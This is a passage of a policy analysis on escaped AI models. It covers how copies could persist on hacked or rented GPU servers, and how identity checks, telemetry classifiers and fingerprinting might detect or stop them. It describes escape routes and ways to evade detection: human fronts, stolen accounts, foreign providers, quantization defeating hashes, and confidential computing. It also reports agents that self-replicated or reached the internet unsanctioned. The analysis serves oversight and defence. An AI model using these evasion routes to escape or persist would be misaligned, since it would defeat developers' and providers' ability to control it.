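Miners would also interfere with a hidden model. Lumelsky and Elbaz found several groups fighting over the same Ray servers, and some of their software shut down any other program that used more than a quarter of the processor. If a model can easily hack a server, so can others, and an intruder who wants the GPUs may remove the model before the owner does.

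An escaped model could need far fewer hacked machines than cryptocurrency mining does, which would leave investigators much less to find. Mining earns little per machine, so criminals need thousands of machines to make it worthwhile, and attacks on that scale attract security companies' attention. A single copy of a large model on one good server could do useful work for dozens of agents.

### Which models could live on hacked machines?

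The lifetimes in the table are rough judgements drawn from the evidence about miners and other intruders, and nobody has measured them for AI models. The hardware figures come from earlier sections, and the one for Claude Fable 5 is based on Li's estimate of its size.

| Model | Smallest practical hardware | Likely hosts | How long one copy might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 30-billion-weight model at 4 bits | 1 gaming GPU | Home PCs, workstations, small cloud machines | Weeks to months |
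| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 H100s | Servers at universities, startups and cloud providers | Days to weeks |
| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits | 4 B200s | Recent eight-GPU servers | Days, or weeks if the GPUs are idle |
| Claude Fable 5 at 8 bits | 3 B200 nodes (1–9) | Clusters at neoclouds and AI companies | Hours to days |

A population of small models could probably survive on hacked machines indefinitely, even though each copy would eventually disappear. Small models have many possible hosts, and each copy only has to produce one successor, on average, before the machine's owner finds it. That would take about three attacks on suitable machines at Qwen3.6-27B's 33% success rate, or about 17 at the 6% rate of Qwen3.5-122B on the third hop. Even 17 attempts would take less than a day at the speed of Palisade's chain, so time isn't a serious limit if the model can find enough targets. Better-defended targets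 would require more attempts, perhaps many more.

A frontier model would struggle to survive on hacked servers. Few clusters could host it, their owners have good reasons to watch them, and after each discovery it would have to find another cluster and copy terabytes of data. If it needs several nodes, they would most likely belong to one owner, who could remove the whole copy at once. It could still use a hacked cluster briefly, for example to earn or steal enough money to rent hardware. The OpenAI agents spent four days inside Hugging Face, which would be long enough to do a great deal of work.

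The persistent botnet Amodei warned about would have the same weakness if a large model directed it from a hacked GPU server. Losing that server would stop the model unless another copy was ready to take over.

Sutskever's scenario is the main exception to these short lifetimes. An intruder that gained administrator rights at a neocloud could reach many suitable nodes at once and might be able to interfere with the provider's monitoring. It could move copies between idle machines over fast internal links, so the other copies might survive if one was discovered. Nobody has shown an AI doing this, and the provider could still cut the power to the building. But that would cut off every customer, so the provider might hesitate while it worked out which machines the intruder was using.

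## Would customer identity checks at cloud providers stop it?

Cloud providers can check the identity of anyone who rents a server, but not of someone who hacks into one. Banks have long had to make such checks under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. They collect a new customer's name and address, check them against documents or databases, and keep the records in case investigators need them. Many cloud providers decide for themselves how much to ask, and some ask for little more than payment. The US government has been trying to change this since 2021.

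### The US proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021. It directed the Commerce Department to propose identity checks for foreign customers of US cloud companies, because foreign hackers could rent American servers for their attacks. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to require the same companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with hacking.

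Commerce combined the two in a draft rule in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the department's export controls. The text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

The draft covers any US company that rents out processing, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. It makes no exception for free trials or for small machines. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, the provider would have to collect:

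- the customer's name, address, email address and phone number
- the places from which the customer will use the service
- the source of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet

The provider would also have to record the IP address and time of each log-in. If the customer is a company, the provider would need the names of its beneficial owners, the people who control the company or own at least a quarter of it.

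The provider would then have to verify these details. If it couldn't form a reasonable belief about who the customer was, it would follow its written procedures on whether to refuse, restrict, close or more closely monitor the account. Foreign companies that resell US cloud services would have to make the same checks.

The provider has to make a reasonable effort to confirm that a customer and all its beneficial owners are "US persons", a term that includes anyone located in the United States. Once it has confirmed this, none of the other duties apply to the account.

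The draft would also require a provider to report when it knew that a foreign customer's business could result in the training of a large model, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Knowledge here includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider couldn't avoid the duty by ignoring the signs. BIS left it to later rules to define how large a model would trigger a report.

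The draft's reports cover training, which it defines as a process by which a model learns from data. An escaped copy that only runs finished weights learns nothing in this sense, so its provider would have nothing to report, even though the draft's list of dangerous abilities includes evading human control through deception.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed one of the draft rule's two legal bases, though the identity checks rest mainly on the 2021 order. AGORA's copy from March 2025 lists the rule as proposed, not enacted. It is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn it since. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, a July 2026 review by the law firm Freshfields of US limits on remote access to chips, mentions no duty to check customers' identities, which suggests that the rule had not taken effect by then.

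### Export rules that reach cloud customers

More recent US rules reach cloud customers through export controls on chips. The government can block a company from exporting advanced GPUs, so it can also set conditions on who may use them after export.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It allows exports of H200s and similar chips to China and Macau case by case. BIS previously presumed it would refuse them. The company receiving the chips must run "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) checks to prevent unauthorised remote use, and the exporter must list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Unlike the 2024 draft, the rule explicitly mentions inference as well as training.

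Of the US conditions, this one probably comes closest to covering a hidden copy, but it may apply to very few machines. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then, and NVIDIA later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

On 12 January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS a more direct power. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that BIS did not treat the sale of cloud computing as an export, and that the bill would let it regulate remote access and issue penalties. The bill was waiting for a Senate vote in July, according to Freshfields. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud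 infrastructure too narrowly.

BIS acted before the Senate did, with an interim rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to some data centres, anywhere in the world. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the requirement applies when the supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another restricted country. Chips that are already installed can fall under the rule if their use changes.

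The November rule indirectly makes foreign data centres check their customers. A supplier has to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks, including whether people or companies from restricted countries own or control its customers. If the data centre won't provide it, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre that wants American chips therefore has a strong reason to keep records. But the rule is about Chinese and other restricted companies, and a data centre could satisfy it without asking what its other customers run.

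The same rule removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the Biden administration had included in its AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so removing the control makes little practical difference.

Congress may go further in restricting customers by country. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three chip bills to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed. The Remote Access Security Act is not among the three, but one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban China's remote access to the most advanced chips, according to Lau and colleagues.

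Other governments have done less to identify cloud customers, with the likely exception of China. China's Cybersecurity Law requires many network services to verify their users' real names, and Chinese cloud companies generally ask for this before renting out a server on the mainland. The EU's AI Act mostly regulates those who develop, sell or use AI systems, while EU and UK cybersecurity rules for cloud companies cover the security of the companies' own systems. None of these seems to include a general duty to identify everyone who rents a GPU. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Those disclosures would show where GPUs are but not who is renting them.

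### Rules written for training

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim made an influential case for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in cloud computing. They propose checking only customers whose computing use exceeds a threshold. The government would set the threshold high enough to cover only frontier model development, and would adjust it as technology changed. Providers would keep records on these customers and report any who seemed high-risk. They note that a provider can suspend a cloud customer at any time, whereas a government can't easily recall a chip after its sale.

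The proposal suits its purpose, because training a frontier model takes thousands of GPUs for weeks or months, and few customers need that many. A copy of a finished model needs far less. Executive Order 14110 used 10²⁶ operations as its reporting line for training. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a node of eight performs

8 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 8 × 10²¹

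operations in a month of 2.6 million seconds. That is about 12,000 times below the line, so the node would take a thousand years to reach it. Counting in 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast on these GPUs, would still leave five hundred.

The November 2026 rule has a much lower threshold. It is based on the computing power a data centre makes available at one time, so it is the same whether the customer is training a model or running one. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed that BIS uses in its export rules. According to TechCrunch figures cited by The Vanguard USA, this equals about 750 H100s, or 94 nodes. The table compares the two thresholds with the hosting needs from earlier sections.

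| What is running | H100 nodes | Share of the November 2026 threshold | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits | 1 | 1% | 1,000 years |
| Claude Fable 5 at 8 bits (Li's central estimate) | 7 | 7% | 140 years |
| A model with 10 trillion weights | 20 | 21% | 50 years |
| A fleet of 1,000 nodes | 1,000 | 1,070% | 1 year |

A single copy of any of these models stays far below both thresholds. At $14,600–23,400 per node, someone could spend $1.4–2.2 million a month on H100s before reaching the November threshold. Spreading a large fleet over several sites wouldn't necessarily avoid the threshold, because BIS counts linked data centres together if they share work or resources. But the threshold applies only to computing power for companies from restricted countries, so a fleet of any size that served nobody from those countries would not need a licence under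 this part of the rule.

To catch one copy of Mistral Large 4, the threshold for identity checks would have to be about eight data-centre GPUs. Many startups and university groups rent that many, so providers would have to check far more customers than Egan and Heim intended. The identity checks in the 2024 draft avoid the need for a threshold by applying to rentals of any size, but they would burden a foreign student who rents a small web server as well as someone who rents a GPU cluster.

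### The checks, case by case

If the 2024 draft became law and providers followed it, how well it worked against an escaped model would depend on how the model, or the person running it, got an account.

Identity checks would most easily catch a model that has copied itself out and has no human helper. The provider would have to ask for a name and verify it, and the model has none of its own. Paying in cryptocurrency wouldn't avoid this, because the provider would have to record the wallet and still identify the customer. The model could claim to be somebody else, though. The draft lets providers verify customers without seeing any documents, and the quality of these checks would vary. In AISI's 2025 paper on RepliBench, models could rent cloud machines but struggled to pass KYC checks. Even imperfect checks might therefore stop a model acting alone, although newer models may be better at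 passing them.

With **a human front**, a real person opens the account with real documents. The check correctly identifies that person, but the provider learns nothing about the model. The requirement to name beneficial owners doesn't help either, because the draft defines a beneficial owner as an individual, and an individual as a natural person. A model that ran a company through hired staff would exercise substantial control in the ordinary sense, but the company could truthfully leave it off the form. If everyone involved was in the United States, the exemption would apply as well.

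The checks could still deter a person from renting a server for stolen weights, because their own name would be in the records. That is a serious risk for an ordinary criminal, but a much smaller one for a government's agent abroad or a contractor who doesn't know that the client is an AI.

**A stolen account** would get around an identity check at sign-up, because the real customer has already passed it. This happened at Rackspace's Spot service, where intruders started programs in existing customers' clusters. The draft's only relevant provisions are the log of internet addresses and a requirement to verify customers' details periodically. Both could help investigators afterwards, but neither would reliably stop a copy from starting. To detect it, the customer would have to notice the bill or the provider would have to notice unusual use.

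The draft anticipates resellers. US providers would have to make sure that their foreign resellers identify customers, and a company that only resells US services could adopt the original provider's programme. The draft is weaker against the informal subletting that SemiAnalysis found during the GPU shortage. It describes a reseller account as one that exists to supply third parties, so a foreign company that rented a cluster for its own work and later sublet the spare half might not fit the description. Even if it did, it would be easy to miss.

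According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the November 2026 rule also covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of companies from restricted countries. A similar duty to identify the final user would help against escaped models, but nobody has written one.

Even a well-known intermediary can be hard to judge. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and one of NVIDIA's major customers, faced allegations that it had helped to supply restricted chips to China. According to Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents spent months investigating it before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025. Commerce put Megaspeed on its export blacklist only on 23 November 2026, about a year later, and an escaped model could do a great deal in that time.

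A foreign company with its own data centre outside the United States isn't a US provider, so the 2024 draft wouldn't cover it. The November 2026 rule could apply to it because of its chips, but only if it supplied enough computing power to companies from restricted countries. Neither would normally cover a European provider that rented one node to an unknown customer.

Customers move when one country tightens its rules. Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best American chips rented them in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports "for an entity" based in China in October 2023, but took another three years to state clearly that this included renting. It now maintains that the older rule already covered some of these rentals. An escaped model or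 a thief could also look abroad, and would need only one provider.

### What banks have achieved with the same checks

Banks have much more experience of KYC than cloud companies, yet their checks evidently don't keep most criminal money out. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze well under 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the money that criminals launder through the financial system.

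A company can hide who is behind a cloud account, and the firms that set up companies don't always check who their clients are. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify their clients, but 48% of the replies included no request for proper identification, and 22% included no request for any identity documents.

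If GPU sellers were equally lax, a customer who approached ten of them at random would have a chance of

1 − 0.78¹⁰ ≈ 92%

of finding at least one that asked for no documents. Sellers are probably not equally lax, and the GPU shortage lets them be choosy. But the calculation shows why an average level of compliance says little about whether a single copy can find a host.

The seizure figure also understates the effect of bank checks, because it leaves out the people they deter from trying to launder money and the fees that launderers charge those who do. Without any checks, criminals could use banks in their own names. KYC has made laundering slower and more expensive, and it gives investigators a trail in the cases they pursue, but it hasn't made laundering rare.

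Banks and cloud providers differ in two ways that matter for escaped models. A launderer usually needs to move money repeatedly, which gives the bank many chances to become suspicious, but an operator of a stolen model may need only a few hours on one server. However, a cloud provider that discovers a copy late can still switch off the machine, whereas a bank that discovers a launderer late often finds that the money has already moved to another country. Switching off the machine doesn't undo what the copy has already done or delete other copies of the weights.

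### What imperfect checks could still do

The case for the checks is stronger for a fleet than for a single copy. Suppose that a provider catches a false customer only 20% of the time. One account then has an 80% chance of getting through. A fleet of 1,000 nodes split into rentals of 20 needs 50 accounts, and the chance that none of them is caught is

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.001%.

Even if the provider caught only 5%, the chance would be about 8%. This assumes that each account faces a separate check, so it doesn't apply to a convincing company that signs one large contract. Losing one account wouldn't shut down the fleet, but it would give investigators a payment method, a set of internet addresses and perhaps a name to compare with other accounts.

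Comparing accounts across companies would matter even more, because the earlier estimate that repeated attempts could raise a model's chance of replicating from 13% to 77% assumes the attempts are independent. If a provider that refused a customer warned the others, extra attempts would raise that chance much less. The 2024 draft restricts who may see customer records but allows US providers to share threat information with one another.

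Identity checks also take time. The delay would matter little to a patient human thief, but a model that copies itself out has to arrange its new host before the developer stops the original. If a provider took two days to verify a new customer, that would use up almost a fifth of the eleven days that OpenAI's agents had in July. OpenAI says it has since installed faster alarms, so a model might now have less than two days.

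For the same reason, providers may only need to check identity thoroughly when a new customer asks for a whole GPU server or several linked ones. Small copies could still run undetected on rented single GPUs, but the models that most need a data centre could not run in one until the provider approved the customer. Customers with long contracts already go through similar checks, so the extra burden would fall mainly on people who want a large machine immediately and for a short time.

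Customer records remain useful even when an identity check fails. The 2024 draft would make providers keep them for at least two years after the customer closed the account or last used it, which would allow an investigation to start late. It might have to, because thefts and intrusions can go unnoticed for a long time. The group that mined cryptocurrency on Ray servers may have been active for 14 months before Oligo discovered it. If investigators learned of a model's theft a year later, they could look for foreign customers who began renting suitable servers in the weeks after the theft, and see how they had paid. They would have no such records for verified US customers, because the draft exempts those accounts.

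## Could a provider recognise an escaped model from what it can observe?

When identity checks fail, a provider can still try to recognise an escaped model from how it uses the hardware. Providers already measure their machines constantly, mainly to bill customers correctly and find faults. They can tell a good deal from these measurements about how heavily a machine is being used, but much less about what it is running.

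### What providers measure

For *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) read the privacy policies of large and small providers and conducted six interviews with providers. The first two columns of the table summarise their findings, and the last applies them to an escaped model.

| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it could reveal about an escaped copy |
|---|---|---|
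| Name, payment details, log-in addresses and times | Yes, but customers can falsify much of it | Who claims to be renting |
| Type and number of GPUs, hours of use | Yes, for billing | The largest model that would fit |
| Power draw, traffic between servers | Usually | Whether the GPUs are busy |
| Volume of data entering and leaving | Yes, and some providers charge for it | When a large file arrived |
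| How busy each GPU's processor and memory are | Some providers do | Roughly what kind of work it is |
| Code, data, weights, and the text a model reads and writes | No, by design | Which model is running |

Only the information in the last row identifies a model, and Heim and colleagues conclude that a provider can't check it without looking at the customer's code or data. The provider can close an account, but it can't yet block a particular model from all its machines. Their paper is more than two years old, but the limit on checking comes largely from what providers promise their customers, so it has probably not changed much.

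What a provider can observe also depends on the type of rental. On a virtual machine, the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can usually read the GPUs' sensors. On a "bare metal" server, the customer controls all the software. The provider still controls the network and can measure the server's power supply, but Heim and colleagues rate the GPU readings as difficult to collect.

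### Training is easy to recognise

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested how much a provider could learn from telemetry, meaning sensor readings that don't expose a customer's data. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's GPUs supply without slowing down:

- how busy the processor and the memory are
- the amount of memory in use
- power draw and temperature
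- two clock speeds
- the data flowing each way between the GPU and the rest of the server

These readings were taken once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. The GPUs were training a model in 867 of the runs and doing inference in 352. The other 185 runs included scientific simulations, video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and idle machines.

The researchers divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as averages and repeating patterns. They then used a random forest, a method in which hundreds of decision trees vote on the answer, to decide whether each window showed training. The classifier was right 98.2% of the time, recognising 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06% of the other work. It was still more than 99% accurate on a type of GPU missing from the data used to build it.

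The method works because training requires extra computation. After the model produces an output, training software works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as producing the output. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference. The classifier has to use changes in the readings over time, because a single reading isn't enough to distinguish training from other work. Of 286 non-training setups that Rahman and Tajdari measured on one type of H100, 101 had a ratio of calculation to memory traffic in the range typical of training.

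Disguised training was harder to recognise. Over five rounds, the researchers invented disguises and rebuilt the classifier with examples of them. The rebuilt classifier caught every disguise it had examples of, but only 43–87% of the hardest new ones, which were designed with full knowledge of an earlier version. When the training ran on several GPUs, it caught at least 99.6% of even unfamiliar disguises.

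These results are useful to a regulator looking for secret training runs. They could also help detect a thief who has to retrain a heavily compressed model, but the classifier would flag every startup that trains its own model as well.

### Inference looks like everyone else's inference

This classifier flags training, so even a perfect version wouldn't flag an escaped model that is only being run. Rahman and Tajdari didn't try to tell one model from another, and their classifier puts models as different as TinyLlama and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 in the same category.

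Telling models apart would be difficult even with a classifier built for it. Two models with the same design do the same arithmetic whatever their weights are, so a stolen model and a legitimate one could produce almost identical readings. Memory readings are also of limited use, because programs such as vLLM normally reserve most of a GPU's memory in advance, whatever the size of the model.

A closed model may have an unusual design, which more detailed measurements might reveal. Rahman and Tajdari cite a system called WAVE that distinguishes families of inference work with 87–93% accuracy, using 24 measurements of the individual programs running on the GPU. But WAVE makes jobs take 13 to 54 times as long, a slowdown no provider could impose on all its customers. They also cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic field around a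 GPU's power cable. This method would require a sensor on every machine, and it's unclear whether it would work for a model divided among eight GPUs.

Even the 98.2% figure for distinguishing training from inference is less certain for an escaped model, because Rahman and Tajdari didn't test inference servers that handle many users at once. Those servers are probably the closest match to one copy of the model running dozens of agents.

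Telemetry is more useful for spotting a change in one customer's behaviour, which could reveal a copy on a hacked server. If a university's cluster normally trains models in the daytime and suddenly runs inference all night, the provider can ask the university whether it knows why. The provider can do the same when a reserved cluster becomes busy after sitting idle for weeks. Asking takes little effort and exposes no data. This method wouldn't help with a new account, which has no history.

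The readings also have to be genuine, unlike those on the hacked Ray cluster that hid a miner. Rahman and Tajdari say their method needs hardware that stops anyone who controls the software from altering the readings. Measuring power outside the server is a partial substitute. In their test on a desktop computer, each extra watt the GPU reported during ordinary work matched about 0.97 extra watts on a plug-in power meter.

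### Linking jobs at different providers

A developer could try to avoid a reporting threshold by dividing a training run among several providers. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect this by pooling their records. Seferis and Fist haven't tested their procedure on real data. It assumes that fewer than ten providers can support frontier training, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using codes in place of names.

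Each provider would check a job's total number of operations, its operations per second, and the speed of the links between its nodes against thresholds. A job that exceeds any of them would count as possible training. Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴ total operations, a hundredth of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110, so that providers would still detect the parts of a divided training run.

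The procedure next collects all of one customer's possible training jobs and adds together those that ran one after another, or at the same time while exchanging more than a set amount of data. If their total computation or combined speed is too high, somebody inspects them. Seferis and Fist argue that disguises can't defeat this, because a disguise can add computation to a job but can't remove any. They would set the speed limit low enough that a frontier training run below it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date.

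They don't apply the method to inference, and most of it wouldn't carry over. Spreading 10²⁶ operations over three years gives a speed limit of

10²⁶ ÷ (9.5 × 10⁷ seconds) ≈ 10¹⁸ operations a second,

which is the output of about 330 H100 nodes at 40% of capacity, far more than one copy of a frontier model needs. A single node would take about ten years to reach even the lower total of 10²⁴. A copy spread over several nodes might exceed the threshold for link speed, but it would still fall far short of the combined limits.

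Separate copies of a finished model also don't have to exchange data, while the parts of a training run have to keep sending each other updates to the weights. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that their method would fail if those parts could work almost independently, as the copies already can. Agents running on the copies might coordinate by text, but 1,000 messages of 5 kilobytes each total only 5 megabytes, about the size of one photograph.

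When an escaped model copies itself to a new machine, that machine has to receive hundreds of gigabytes of weights. If the weights come directly from the first copy's account, providers that pooled their traffic records could look for a transfer of that size between two accounts, followed by steady inference on the receiving account. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule, and it would also flag any company that copied its own model to a second provider.

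### Recognising one particular model

The most direct method would be to examine the weights. A developer could calculate a hash of each weight file, a short code that depends on every bit in the file, and give the hashes to providers without revealing the weights. If a provider scanned stored files and found a matching hash, the file would almost certainly be a copy. But changing a single bit produces a completely different hash, and quantization changes nearly every weight, so a provider with only the original files' hashes wouldn't recognise a 4-bit copy.

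A looser fingerprint might still identify a model after its weights have been compressed, because the compressed weights approximate the originals. A provider could compare patterns in the weights' values across the model's layers. That would take more computing, and the developer would have to reveal more about a model it wants to keep secret.

A model's answers can also identify it. Models differ in their phrasing, the obscure facts they have memorised and the mistakes they make. Li's estimates of model size relied on differences in models' factual knowledge, and a developer could use a similar set of questions to compare a suspected copy with its own model. This should still work after moderate quantization, since a model that scores about the same at 8 bits presumably gives similar answers. A match wouldn't be conclusive, because a model trained on the original's output may share these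 traits.

The bigger problem for a provider is getting the model's answers, because it doesn't normally read what its customers' models write, and an escaped model needn't answer questions from strangers. Output signatures are therefore probably more useful for confirming a suspicion, or for websites that deal with the model's agents, than for searching a data centre.

A provider can see the weights arrive without reading them. At four bits per weight, a model the size of Mistral Large 4 takes up 525 GB. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the transfer takes

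525 × 10⁹ × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 4,200 seconds,

or 70 minutes, and at ten gigabits per second it takes seven. The source of the transfer is informative as well. A file this size from Hugging Face is probably an openly published model or dataset, whereas a closed model would have to come from somewhere else. But so do companies' backups, training data and private models.

Quantization makes the size a weaker clue. The same model can take up four times as much space at 16 bits as at 4 bits, so a developer could give providers only a rough range of sizes to look for. The clue is also brief, because the weights don't need to be transferred again once they are in place.

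### Encrypted memory and private data

Confidential computing would block most of these methods. NVIDIA's H100 and recent server processors from AMD and Intel can keep a customer's code and data in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want this protection. Heim and colleagues add that it could stop governments from forcing a provider to hand over sensitive data, which may matter to a customer who rents servers abroad.

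The table shows how quantization and confidential computing would affect each method. The ratings are judgements based on how the methods work, because there are no published tests of any of them against an escaped model.

| Method | What the provider has to see | Effect of quantization | Effect of confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weight files | Stored files | Defeats it | Defeats it if the stored files are encrypted too |
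| Looser fingerprint | Stored files or GPU memory | Weakens it | Defeats it if the stored files are encrypted too |
| Output signature | The model's answers | Weakens it slightly | Defeats it unless the model answers outsiders |
| Inbound transfer | Volume, time and source of traffic | Makes the size less certain | Little or none |

The same hardware could also help providers detect escaped models, because it can produce a signed statement about what a customer has loaded. This could let the customer prove which model is running without revealing anything else. A provider could ask for this proof from anyone who rents a full GPU server. When Heim and colleagues wrote, nobody had fully validated such techniques in commercial use. Companies with private models would also have to register them somewhere, or the provider would have nothing to compare the proof with.

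Even when memory isn't encrypted, providers can't search it freely. They generally promise to access customers' data only with permission, to keep their systems working, or when the law requires it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also requires a legal basis for each use of personal data. Weights may contain little personal data, but a full scan would also process the files and memory around them, which can include users' conversations. Telemetry is less intrusive, although Heim and colleagues say providers would have to explain in their terms how they collect and use the more detailed readings.

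The law makes exceptions. Providers must report child sexual abuse material, for example, and lawmakers could require them to report stolen weights too. A court can also order a provider to hand over the contents of one account, but investigators first need a reason to suspect that account.

### Three thousand false alarms

Escaped models are presumably very rare, so even an accurate test would mostly flag innocent customers. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a provider has 100,000 customers, one of whom is hosting an escaped model, and that its test wrongly flags 3% of the others. The number of false alarms would be

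100,000 × 0.03 = 3,000.

Even if the test always caught the real case, only about one alarm in 3,000 would be correct. An investigator spending an hour on each alarm would need about a year and a half to check them all. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000.

The 3% is close to the false-alarm rate in Rahman and Tajdari's study, but their classifier looks for training. No published test for escaped models exists to supply a better number. Their rate also seems to apply to 30-second windows rather than to customers. If errors in different windows were independent, a customer would have a

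1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of at least one false alarm in 50 minutes. Errors are in fact likely to cluster in a few unusual jobs, and a provider could wait for repeated alarms before acting. Still, a provider can't simply read a rate per customer off the published accuracy.

The provider can also require stronger evidence before it raises an alarm, but it will then miss more real cases. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to choose this, because flagging legitimate customers is bad for business. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if providers had to report customers to a regulator.

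Combining several tests would reduce false alarms faster. If three tests each wrongly flagged 3% of customers and their errors were independent, only about three of the 100,000 would fail all three. But they probably wouldn't be independent. A startup launching its first AI product might have a new account, a large inbound transfer and GPUs that run inference day and night. Requiring customers to fail all three tests would also miss more escaped models. If each test caught 80% of them, the three together would catch only about half.

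A quick warning from the developer would help more. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 customers started using a server large enough for the missing model in the two days after it escaped. Testing only those customers would produce about six false alarms, few enough to investigate properly. OpenAI's agents had been reaching the internet for eleven days before the alert in July. If the developer took that long to notice the escape, the group might grow to 1,100 customers and the false alarms to 33. That is still manageable, but the search would miss a copy that was stored on a disk but not yet running, or one running in an account that already used large servers.

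### Copies that spread faster than people respond

A model that copies itself onto hacked machines leaves more traces than one that only does inference. Air and colleagues, drawing on their self-replication experiments at Palisade, list large file transfers, unusual patterns of GPU use, new copies of the vLLM program and network scanning (probing other machines for weaknesses). A cloud provider can see some of these from outside, but usually only the customer can see which programs are running.

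Network scanning is probably the most useful sign on the list, because an ordinary inference customer has no reason to do it. Providers already monitor their networks for abuse, so they wouldn't need a special test for AI. However, scanning is a sign of an attack, and a copy that stays on one machine and works quietly may never scan anything.

Air and colleagues give four reasons why detection is hard in practice. Their agents transferred the weights in different ways and set up each new copy differently, so a defender can't rely on one fixed pattern. Large transfers and new inference servers are also routine at companies that work with AI. Finally, each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of 10 days to discover an intruder, according to the 2024 edition of Mandiant's annual report. Mandiant's newer figure is 14 days.

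In 10 days, there is time for 240 to 480 replications one after another. If the chance of discovery is the same in every hour, a copy on a machine with a 10-day median has only a

1 − 0.5^(1 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.3%

chance of being found in its first hour.

The comparison understates how quickly defenders would detect a large group of copies. Finding any one copy could reveal that a model is spreading, so each new copy gives defenders another chance. With a 14-day median for each machine and independent discoveries, the median time to find the first of 100 copies would be 14 days divided by 100, or less than three and a half hours. The finder would still have to recognise it as an escaped model rather than an ordinary intruder's software, and then warn other owners.

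A single copy on a rented server would give defenders far fewer chances to detect it. If it paid its bills and never tried to spread, the provider would see one large transfer followed by ordinary inference, and might have no reason to look more closely until somebody complained about what the model was doing elsewhere.

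## Once found, could the copies be shut down?

Suppose a developer traces complaints about an AI agent to a rented node of eight GPUs, and its investigators are fairly sure the node is running a copy of the developer's model. The provider could switch the node off within seconds, but the developer first has to reach someone there who can do it and persuade them to act against a paying customer.

### The first call

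In *How do you shut down an escaped model?*, a question on an AI safety forum, the writer asks whether AWS staff would respond sensibly if someone phoned to report a rogue AI on one of the company's servers, and whether they would have the legal right to turn it off. The writer suspects that running a rogue AI there breaks no law.

AWS wouldn't need such a law to shut down a copy, because its customer agreement lets it suspend an account immediately, on notice, if the customer's use threatens security, could be fraudulent or could expose AWS to legal claims. Other large providers have similar terms. A copy that attacked other computers or signed up under a false name would give AWS clear grounds for suspension. A copy that paid honestly and did harmless work would be a harder case, but hosting stolen weights could expose AWS to claims once the developer had complained.

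AI developers seem to have no dedicated channel for reporting an escaped model to cloud providers, although some companies may have private arrangements. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised, and calls for standard procedures for each kind of company involved. Atlantic Council's *Securing Cloud Infrastructure for AI* (2026) also calls efforts to secure the cloud fragmented and voluntary. The leading developers rent so much computing from the hyperscalers that they could probably reach senior staff there quickly, but a small neocloud may offer only an email address for complaints.

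A provider can't normally see which model a customer is running, so the developer would also have to supply evidence that the provider can check against its own records, such as the times and internet addresses of the agents' activity elsewhere.

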